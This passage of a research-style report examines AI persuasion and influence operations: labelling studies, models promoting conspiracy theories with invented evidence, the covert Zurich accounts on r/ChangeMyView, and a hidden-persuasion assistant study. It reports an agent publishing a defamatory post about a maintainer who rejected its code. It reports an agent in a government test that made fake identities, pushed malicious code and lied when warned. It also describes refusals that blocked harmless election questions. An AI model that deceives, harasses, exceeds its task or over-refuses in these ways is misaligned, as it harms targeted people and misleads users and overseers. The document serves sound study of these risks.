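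No experiment has tested this trade-off outside live chat, so its effects elsewhere can only be inferred. Forum readers see the finished post but not how long it took to write. In some communities a 500-word post full of statistics is normal, so an account there might be able to use the models' most persuasive style without looking odd.

A second experiment by Costello and colleagues partly supports this. A single message tailored to the participant's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full dialogue (range 58% to 101%). However, a human forum user can also spend an evening on a post and paste in prepared evidence, so the models' lead over a committed human writer might be smaller on a forum than in a timed chat, even if posing as human reduces their persuasiveness less there.

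The restriction also matters less to an operation with many accounts. Software that waits 92 seconds before answering one person can answer others in the meantime, while a debater can hold only one conversation properly at a time. If each slow conversation is about as persuasive as one with a coached debater, the operation's total influence depends mainly on how many people will talk to it. Several accounts in one discussion could also show a reader more claims than a single person plausibly would, though the extra claims might add little, and accounts that keep supporting each other may attract suspicion.

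Repeated conversations could loosen the limit in a similar way, because an account that talks to someone every few days for a month can make many claims without ever writing a long message. It is unknown whether the effects of these claims would add up or fade as quickly as those of a single conversation.

### What an account gains by posing as human

If an AI persuaded people equally well when they knew it was an AI, disguising it would bring little benefit to weigh against these drawbacks. Several experiments have tested whether it does by changing what people believe about the writer while keeping the writer the same.

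Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. They labeled the message as written by an expert AI or by a human policy expert, or left it unlabeled. The messages shifted opinion by 9.7 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. Messages labeled as human shifted opinion 1.0 point more than those labeled as AI, but the interval runs from 0.8 points less to 2.9 points more, so a modest advantage for seeming human remains possible. Calling the AI an expert may also have weakened the label's effect.

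Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had the same model discuss conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs with 955 people, introducing it either as an AI or as an "expert". They found no significant difference between the two groups. Only 45% of those told they were talking to an expert described their partner in a way that showed they thought it was human, and 21% suspected an AI.

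Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) got a different result in a later experiment, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They recruited people with negative attitudes to Covid vaccines and had a model argue against a Covid conspiracy theory each participant believed. Belief fell by about 7 points when the model was presented as an AI, and by about 13 points when it was presented as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

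This is the strongest evidence that posing as human helps, but the comparison may exaggerate the gain. The researchers removed 87 people who doubted their partner was human, which left about 180 in that group, and those who remained may have been easier to influence. If the 87 had stayed in the analysis and not changed their minds at all, the advantage of the human label would have shrunk from 5.9 points to less than 2.

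Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, which seemed to explain much of the difference. An account posing as a committed partisan might not get that benefit. An AI that discloses it is an AI can also lose its reputation for neutrality, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people find a model less persuasive when they see it as politically biased.

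Hiding the purpose of a conversation may matter more than hiding that a chatbot is involved. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment in July 2026, just before the EU's AI Act began requiring providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. All participants heard that the chat came from a campaign promoting a policy. Everyone talked to the same model, and only the accompanying information varied.

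| What participants saw | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 |
| The AI label and the model's instructions, including the order to hide its aim | 6.3 |

The AI label made no difference, probably because almost everyone had already recognised the chatbot. This result therefore can't show what would happen if people discovered that a supposed fellow citizen was a machine. Seeing the instructions halved the persuasive effect. Participants who saw them also argued back more in their heads and wanted heavier penalties for the campaign.

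A plain warning may have less effect. Costello and colleagues told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and belief still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the warning. That difference could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out that the warning cut the effect by more than half. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants also read that the model was instructed to conceal its goal, which may have put them off more than the attempt to persuade them.

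All of these experiments paid people to take part, whereas in ordinary life someone who sees an AI label on a political message can ignore it, and a forum can ban the account. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their design could not measure whether disclosure stops people from engaging at all. If it does, an account that poses as human gets conversations that a labelled one would not, even if its arguments are no more convincing.

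## Inventing accusations and false claims

The models in the persuasion experiments argued mostly about policies, candidates and charities, but a lot of political argument online consists of accusations that someone lied or took money. A language model can invent such an accusation, tailor it to its readers, and defend it when someone objects.

A model told to accuse a mayor of taking bribes from a property developer needs no evidence to adapt the accusation to different readers or to answer their objections. For a parents' group, it can write about a playground that the developer built over. On a forum for shopkeepers, it can blame the bribes for a rise in parking charges. If a reader objects that the mayor voted against the development, the model can reply that it was going to pass anyway, so the mayor could safely vote no.

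The program behind "Serdar Argic" could only insert a name into an accusation written in advance. A language model can invent a new accusation, so readers can't search for an earlier copy. If someone objects, the model may only make the accusation more elaborate, though readers can check each detail it adds.

Models make false accusations for different reasons, which call for different remedies. A user may tell the model to make a false claim. A model may get its facts wrong while arguing hard for something its user sincerely believes. Or an agent may attack someone who is blocking its task, even though nobody told it to.

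### Falsehoods to order

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) introduced DisElect, a set of 2,200 requests for material that a disinformation operation might want in a British election. Most of the 13 models tested broadly complied. For almost all the models released since 2022, human evaluators failed more than half the time to recognise the text as machine-written.

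DisElect also contains 50 harmless requests about elections, and the few models that refused the malicious requests also refused harmless ones. These models were also more likely to refuse to write from a right-wing perspective. Their refusals apparently depended more on the topic than on whether the request was dishonest, which makes them a poor safeguard and means they could also block a voter's ordinary question about an election.

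*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent compliance rates, from four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the last experiment, the researchers used four leading models with their normal safeguards and told the models they could invent evidence. The table covers the conversations in which the model was told to promote the theory.

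| Model | Argued for the theory | Share of claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 declined outright in 15.6% of these conversations. In 62.5% it argued against the theory it was instructed to promote, so people who talked to it believed the theory less afterward. The models that refused in the 2024 test seem to have avoided the subject instead. The other three models in this test mostly promoted the theory as instructed.

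These figures may not apply to a newly invented accusation. The theories people named included the claim that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, which many writers have rebutted, and a model has probably learned from those rebuttals. A new story about a local councillor has no rebuttals to learn from, so even a model like GPT-5.2 might not recognise it as false. The figures also predate newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

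### Talking people into a conspiracy theory

The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o and tested whether it is easier to talk people out of a conspiracy theory than into one. On average it was not. In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version that the researchers had trained further to remove its safeguards. Belief started at an average of about 55, then rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between the rise and the fall could be due to chance.

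However, large changes of mind were more common among people who heard arguments against their theory. Of these, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Promoting a theory persuaded many people that it might have some truth to it, while a smaller number largely gave it up after hearing arguments against it.

The second experiment, with 814 people, used the ordinary GPT-4o that OpenAI offered at the time. The model promoted the theories in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, the same rate as the version without safeguards, and raised belief in them by 11.9 points. One participant went from 49% to 99% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, after a conversation in which the model made up its evidence.

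In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. An automated fact-check found that the share of false claims in favour of the theories fell from 23% to 6%. The model now raised belief by only 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0. In about 15% of the conversations meant to promote a theory, it failed to do so, often because it began setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was about two thirds as large as before.

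Lying therefore helped the model here, whereas instructions to invent evidence did not help in the 2025 British study. The difference is probably due to the topics. There is plenty of true evidence on both sides of an argument about welfare benefits, so a persuader gains little by making more up. But about nine in ten of the conspiracy theories were false according to the fact-check, and there is little true evidence for a false theory. Invented accusations are more like the conspiracy theories, since they also have little true evidence behind them.

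Even so, most of what GPT-4o wrote in favour of the theories was accurate in all three experiments. Belief still rose by 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter of the ordinary model's conversations. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, a fact-checker may confirm that the mayor met the developer twice, as the accusation said, but find that the meetings were about drains.

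It is less clear whether people like a model better when it misleads them. In the first two experiments, participants gave the model that promoted conspiracy theories higher ratings for the strength of its arguments and for telling them something new. When the researchers combined all four experiments and left out conversations in which the model didn't follow its instructions, the model that argued against the theories got higher ratings.

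Political identity was not reliably related to how far people's views shifted, although people who trusted AI more shifted further in both directions. But everyone was discussing a theory they had chosen because they were unsure of it. Supporters of a politician would probably be more resistant to an accusation against that politician.

### Errors nobody asked for

A model can give a user a false accusation that the user didn't want. In the British study, pressing models for facts also made some of them less accurate. An argument about a minister's broken promises may then include one the minister never made.

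Refusals don't help here, because the request is legitimate. Telling the model to be accurate reduces false claims but doesn't eliminate them. When instructed to be truthful, GPT-4o made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, and 6% of them were false, which is roughly two false claims for every three conversations. A user who believes the cause is just may not check the claims before posting them.

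### An agent's attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Maintainers decide which changes from outsiders go into the code. Matplotlib requires every submission to involve a person who understands the change, so when an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change in February 2026, Shambaugh closed the submission. The agent responded with a blog post attacking him by name.

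The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which is Shambaugh's own account, quotes the post at length. The agent had gone through his past contributions to make him look like a hypocrite, searched the internet for personal information about him, and presented invented details as facts. It claimed he had rejected the code because he feared AI would make him worthless. "It's insecurity, plain and simple," it wrote. It also called the decision prejudice, a serious charge among programmers who believe in judging code on its merits.

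Unlike a generic accusation, this one used Shambaugh's real history and a real decision, and added a motive that nobody can check. A second post drew lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable".

The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a social experiment. According to The Decoder, he has apologised to Shambaugh and says he neither ordered the post nor read it before it went online. If that is true, the agent attacked someone on its own initiative in pursuit of a programming task. But he is unidentified and has a good reason to deny having ordered the attack. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* lists the case under a heading in which the agent "allegedly" published the post.

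A later instalment of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* says that a senior reporter at the technology site Ars Technica, while covering the story, used AI that fabricated quotes. As far as is known, nobody intended any harm.

It is hard to tell how common such attacks are. In November 2026, Matias (2026), who researches online communities, was still asking on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment. He expected both deliberate and unintended cases to become more common.

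### Fake accounts in a government test

More is known about an incident in July 2026 because the people who ran the agents kept complete records. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set agents a hacking exercise to find a piece of data in a simulated network. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

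In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the exercise. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. Other agents later found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

When another user warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it then swapped in a new malicious version while publicly claiming to have corrected an accidental mistake. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the agent as replying, "I don't think your warning is fair." The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

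Mythos 5 invented a group of supporters and an innocent explanation but, unlike MJ Rathbun, did not publish an accusation against anyone. Both inventions would be useful in a political dispute, where a charge seems more credible if several people repeat it and its author has an answer for every doubt.

The test conditions were unusual. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model lacked the cyber safeguards the company uses for general releases. Constantin reports that the instructions also wrongly ruled out the intended solution, which made the exercise nearly impossible to solve within the rules. The faulty instructions can't fully explain the model's behaviour, because AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

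During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation to test whether that belief explained its behaviour. Before the attack began, they edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Even with 16 such additions, the model continued in every replay they observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

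Yet when the researchers asked the model directly about the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues think it was probably doing something like motivated reasoning. Its bad arguments all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. For example, it took a file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too.

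The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four, including three newer Claude models, did so in at most 1% of runs.

The newer Claude models may have behaved better because they recognised the test. They noted that they might be in a test of their behaviour much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs it wrote that its tool results were fabricated. All of these were hacking exercises, so they don't show how often an agent with a political task would act against someone.

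### What limits the harm

Refusals can stop some users who order a lie, but apparently nobody ordered MJ Rathbun or Mythos 5 to lie. Without an order to refuse, an agent has to decide against an attack itself. When Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, among others, held back in the simulated exercises, their reasoning mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. Those three models might attack more often where it is easier, and posting an accusation on a forum is easier than getting malicious code into a software project.

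Corrections worked very well in the conspiracy experiments. After the final ratings, the researchers told people that the model had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, again to below the starting level. The participant who had become 99% sure about the chemicals from aircraft was 10% sure after the correction.

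Few victims of a false accusation could arrange a correction like that. It came immediately, reached everyone who had been misled, and answered the particular claims each person had heard. On a forum, many readers will have moved on before anyone checks the story, and if an account invents a different version for each audience, each version needs its own rebuttal. A correction that answers particular claims also has less to refute when those claims are true and only the impression they give is false.

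People who were paying attention stopped the attack on the software project. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public became suspicious and examined it in a secure environment. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. The project also had an advantage over most political forums, because a maintainer had to approve any code before it was added. On most forums, posts appear immediately and moderators can only remove them afterwards.

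Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. This probably discourages campaigns and companies, which have reputations and money to lose, but it deters hidden accounts much less. Shambaugh calls the post about him defamatory, but its operator is still anonymous, and a court would need someone to hold responsible. Courts in many countries also treat guesses about a person's motives as opinion, which would cover much of what MJ Rathbun wrote, though the case is not evidence of how a court would rule on an agent's post. An accusation against a large group, such as immigrants or teachers, usually gives no individual a right to sue.

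An accusation also does little damage unless people notice it and pass it on. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. When a model argued against the theory, the proportion of people who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude and Grok promoted the theory, each raised private belief in it by more than 20 points on the 100-point scale, but the proportion who would post in favour rose by about 9 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

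Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. Nobody published anything in the experiment, so real behaviour may differ. An operation with its own accounts also doesn't need to persuade anyone to share its claims, but it still has to get people to read them.

MJ Rathbun's post might have remained obscure if Shambaugh had not written about it. He worried more about software than about human readers, who could look up the dispute and see what had happened. If an employer asked a chatbot to review his job application, it might find the post and report that he was a prejudiced hypocrite.

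## Persuasion outside the laboratory

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a subject the researchers have chosen. Outside a study, people can ignore a stranger's argument. Two field experiments have tested how persuasive language models are in more ordinary settings, and their results seem to contradict each other. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum and reported that these changed people's views three to six times as often as human commenters did. A team from Columbia and Yale gave people an AI assistant that quietly argued against their views for eight weeks, and it had almost no effect.

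### The covert accounts on ChangeMyView

The forum r/ChangeMyView has almost 4 million members. They post opinions that they accept may be wrong, on subjects ranging from teachers' pay to the merits of Costco's chicken, and every direct reply has to challenge at least part of the opinion. Posters award a "delta" to any comment that makes them reconsider, a public credit that counts towards the commenter's record.

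The Zurich researchers posted there from November 2024 to March 2025. They have never made their names public, but they circulated a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, that describes their method. A language model first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. Software then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

- **Generic:** the models that wrote the reply saw only the post.
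- **Personalised:** they also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community-aligned:** the reply came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies, and a model acting as judge picked one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked comments for harmful content before they went online, and the accounts waited at least 10 minutes before replying.

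| Who wrote the comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models with guesses about the poster | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Models that saw only the post | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Model trained on the forum's successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers also compared these rates with those of individual members who had made at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised comments did better than 99% of these members and 98% of the experts among them, those who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

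Profiling the posters made little or no difference, which agrees with the British study of 2025. The model trained on the forum's own comments did only about half as well as the others. Blending in might have made its comments less persuasive, but the choice of model could explain the gap just as well, because the generic and personalised replies came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

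### What a delta measures

The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the other 583 were no longer on the forum. If people who delete their posts are less likely to award deltas, leaving those posts out makes the models look more persuasive than they were.

Counting the missing posts could lower the models' overall success rate from about 15% to 6.6%. If the three conditions were about the same size, the published rates imply around 70 deltas for the 478 posts. If none of the missing posts led to a delta, the overall rate would be 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals for the whole experiment that imply a similar rate: 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. These totals may include follow-up replies and comments that Reddit had hidden, so they aren't directly comparable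 with the human rate. But even 6.6% is more than twice the 2.7% for people, so the missing posts probably don't account for the models' whole lead.

The human figure is easy to beat, however, because it covers every direct reply that members wrote, including careless ones, whereas each of the models' comments had been chosen over 15 alternatives. The comparison with experts is fairer. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) adds that the human figure assumes other members weren't also using AI to improve their arguments.

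A delta also doesn't measure how much someone's belief changed. Nobody rated their opinion before and after, there was no control group, and the researchers did not follow up weeks later, when most of the effect might have faded. A poster can award a delta for a small concession. In an exchange the draft reproduces, someone argues that teachers of scarce subjects should earn more, then gives a delta to a commenter who suggests raising pay for all teachers. That person may still think physics teachers should earn more than English teachers.

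### Invented lives

Many of the comments relied on invented personal experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reprints several. One account claimed to be a man who had survived statutory rape at 15. Another criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third cited work at a domestic violence shelter. According to The Decoder, an account arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy claimed to have been a surrogate mother.

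Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive of the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts. They had a language model label the tactics in each comment and checked samples of its labels by hand. In 43% of the comments, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession or a nationality. In 65% it appealed to personal experience, and in 75% to outside sources such as laws or research. Almost all the comments (93%) disagreed with or corrected the poster, but 73% also conceded something.

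Earlier studies of the forum found that most human counter-arguments contain no appeal to authority, and that the rest rely more on experience than on outside sources. Jaidka and Ahmed therefore describe the accounts' style as the reverse of the human one. However, they did not compare the accounts with people replying to the same posts, so some of the difference may come from the topics or from how each study labelled comments.

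The false identities make the models' lead over people harder to interpret. A real shelter worker's account of what she has seen is evidence, so a reader can reasonably change their mind because of it. The models invented such evidence freely, while most human commenters presumably didn't, though they could have. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the lead came from better arguments. The released comments don't help, because they aren't labelled by condition and Jaidka and Ahmed did not test which tactics earned deltas.

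### Who noticed

According to the researchers, no member of the forum ever said they suspected that AI had written the accounts' comments. This fits the experiments in which people failed to spot agents that nobody had warned them about. But some readers may have had doubts and kept them to themselves, because a forum rule discourages members from publicly accusing each other of being fake. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that the rule did not apply to discussion of these accounts.

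Reddit's own systems did much better. Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the researchers' initial 34 accounts within two weeks, as Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. A shadow-banned account can still read the forum, but other people can't see its posts. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* points out that nobody has explained why the other 13 accounts survived.

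The surviving accounts may have been helped by their low volume, about 10 to 15 posts a day between them on a forum that averages 7,000. A higher volume would have given Reddit more evidence for detecting them. The accounts were also only semi-automated, since people set them up and checked what they wrote, so their survival doesn't show that an agent could have avoided detection without human help.

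### The argument over consent

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told the forum's users on 26 April, in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked.

The researchers apologised for breaking the rule but defended the decision. Participants in laboratory studies receive payment and know that someone is observing them, whereas the targets of a real influence operation get no warning. The researchers therefore thought asking for consent would have made the experiment worthless. They also argued that people on this forum ask for arguments against their views, and that a researcher had reviewed every comment.

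The university's ethics committee had, however, advised the researchers beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and follow the platform's rules in full, as quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. This advice was not binding. The moderators say the researchers later switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

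Users who asked to have their views challenged had not agreed to be profiled or lied to about rape. The instructions for the profiling model falsely stated that they had given informed consent and donated their data. The review of comments also missed or let through objectionable material. The Decoder reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

Other researchers condemned the experiment. The title of The Atlantic's article quotes Amy Bruckman, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied online communities for more than 20 years. The research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab was more concerned about the forum. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), she asks whether the forum can still serve its purpose if members no longer trust that they are talking to people.

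The moderators also said that the experiment was unnecessary, because OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. This is only partly convincing, because researchers can use a downloaded copy to compare a model's arguments with those that people wrote, but not to see how an unsuspecting person would respond to them.

The researchers were right that this question matters, and a bioethicist quoted by Ho accepts that deception can be justified in research with high social value. But their design was poorly suited to answering the question. They deceived people who had not agreed to take part, yet they only counted deltas, without a control group or any measure of belief.

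The university at first gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks minimal and said suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The moderators objected that publication would encourage others to do the same. Reddit then banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and within days the researchers decided not to publish. One of them told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats. According to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025), the researchers have since apologised, and the university says it will coordinate with online communities before any similar study.

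The decision not to publish removed the reward that the moderators were worried about. It also means that the 18% figure comes from a short draft that has not been peer reviewed, and outsiders will probably never be able to check it fully.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied hidden persuasion with consenting participants. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a custom-built AI assistant, similar to ChatGPT or Claude, for everyday tasks. The consent form mentioned that participants might encounter persuasive information but did not specify the topic.

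After 3,160 people had used the assistant normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. For 1,422 of them, the assistant received a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. It could do this only when a conversation already touched on a related topic such as jobs, taxes or automation, at most once per conversation, and in one or two sentences. The other two groups used the assistant without this instruction. During the final survey, one of these two groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a chatbot, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

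The researchers expected people to be easy to persuade about basic income, because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday conversations about work and money.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the direction argued (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
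| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The single conversation was therefore about ten times as effective as eight weeks of hints. The interval for the hidden persuasion starts almost exactly at zero, so it may have had no effect. Velez and colleagues note that even a small effect could matter in a close election, but the estimate for the hypothetical vote is very uncertain, with an interval running from 1.6 points against the intended direction to 3.7 points in its favor.

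The models and their instructions were not simply too weak. In a separate test, both models shifted opinions on basic income by more than half a standard deviation in one direct conversation. Hidden persuasion also worked moderately well when people were talking about the subject. In another test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had a hidden instruction similar to the one about basic income. It moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

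### How rarely the subject came up

That condition rarely held in ordinary use. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the treated group's 92,308 conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject.

After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggestions for conversations about money on the home page. Without these changes, reaching as many people as the study eventually did would have taken about 11 more weeks. The researchers were also paying people to have at least ten conversations a week.

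Other political subjects would have been even harder. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04%. The 2026 midterm elections, which were weeks away, came up in about 0.7%. Velez and colleagues cite a similar figure from Anthropic, which found that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

Rarity explains only part of the weak effect, however. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its side at least once by 51 percentage points. If it influenced only those people, dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on the people it reached:

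0.034 / 0.51 = about 0.07 standard deviations

If the assistant had reached everyone, the effect would have roughly doubled but would still have been only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those whose chats offered the fewest, but their views did not shift any further.

One reason may be that passing remarks are less persuasive than a full argument. The sentences about basic income totalled a median of 54 words in each conversation where the assistant raised it, compared with 212 words in the open conversation. People who encountered the subject did so nearly four times on average, so many of them may have read about as many words on it in total as people in the open conversation, but they did not get a connected case with answers to their objections.

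The effect of each remark may also have faded before the final survey, whereas people gave their ratings right after the open conversation. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those the assistant reached was 0.14, twice the overall figure. The researchers caution that these people selected themselves by what they chose to talk about, so the comparison isn't a proper experiment.

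An operator could tell the assistant to raise the subject more often or argue harder, but people would be more likely to notice. Even with the restrained version, participants were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them. They used it just as much during the study but were a little less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

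### Why the results differ

Participants in the basic-income experiment always knew that the assistant was an AI. The researchers hid its purpose, whereas the Reddit accounts posed as human. The experiment therefore tests how often a persuader gets an opportunity to persuade, and doesn't show whether posing as human would help.

| | Accounts on ChangeMyView | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What people thought was writing | Another member of the forum | An AI |
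| Why they were there | To hear objections to their opinion | To get help with something else |
| Typical argument | A comment of 226 words | 54 words in an answer about another subject |
| What the researchers counted | Deltas | Changes in opinion, compared with a control group |

The results most likely differ because the people on Reddit had asked someone to argue with them. They had chosen the subject, written out their reasons and promised to consider replies, so they were much more like the participants in the open conversation about basic income than like people asking an assistant about a trip or a spreadsheet. If so, both experiments agree with the laboratory studies. A model can be very persuasive to someone prepared to follow a whole argument, but has little effect on people who have shown no interest in one.

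The different measures also exaggerate the contrast. Nobody can convert a delta rate of 18% into standard deviations, and if the Zurich researchers had surveyed posters before and after the exchanges, the shift might have looked much less impressive.

An ordinary political forum falls somewhere in between. The assistant had to wait for its subject to come up, but an account on a forum can look for people who are already arguing about rents or immigration and write a long reply that deals only with that subject. In these respects, the basic-income experiment probably understates what a covert account could do.

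Most people who join a political argument, however, have not invited anyone to change their mind. Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics tend to be the most engaged and the hardest to persuade. They can also scroll past a reply, and neither experiment's headline figure accounts for the forum's other readers doing the same. The Zurich researchers counted only what posters did, so they have no evidence about the many people who read a discussion without joining it.

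### The missing experiment

Nobody has measured how an undisclosed AI account affects people's opinions in a political discussion where they did not ask to be persuaded. An experiment to measure this would need to randomly assign people to encounter the account or not, and ask for their opinions privately before, immediately afterwards and some weeks later. It would also need to record how many people read the account's posts, because the average effect across the forum depends on that as much as on the arguments.

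Some participants would have to see the same posts from an account labelled as an AI to separate the effect of hiding that the writer is an AI from the effect of having the opportunity to persuade. A comparison with human persuaders who had the same time and followed the same rules about inventing personal experiences would show whether the models have any advantage in this setting.

The basic-income study partly addresses the problem of consent, because its participants agreed in advance that they might see persuasive material without being told what it would be. Members of a forum built for research could likewise agree that some accounts might not be what they seem. This would make them more suspicious than people elsewhere, though a long study with many ordinary conversations might reduce the difference. On an existing forum, researchers would first need the moderators' permission. ChangeMyView's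 moderators say they are happy to help researchers who approach them beforehand, but will not accept anyone manipulating members.

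## Detecting machine-written text

ChangeMyView's moderators learned about the Zurich accounts only because the researchers told them. Software that recognises a model's writing would make moderators less dependent on such admissions. A detector scores how likely it is that a machine wrote a text, and flags every text that scores above a threshold its user chooses. A lower threshold catches more machine-written text but also produces more false positives.

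Some detectors learn from labelled examples, some measure how predictable the wording is, and others look for a hidden pattern that the model's developer put in the text. All of them work better on long texts than short ones, which is a problem on forums where people argue in a sentence or two.

### Learning from examples

To train a classifier, developers collect thousands of texts, label each one as human or machine, and let software adjust the classifier until its scores match the labels. The developers don't specify which differences matter, so the classifier can learn accidental ones.

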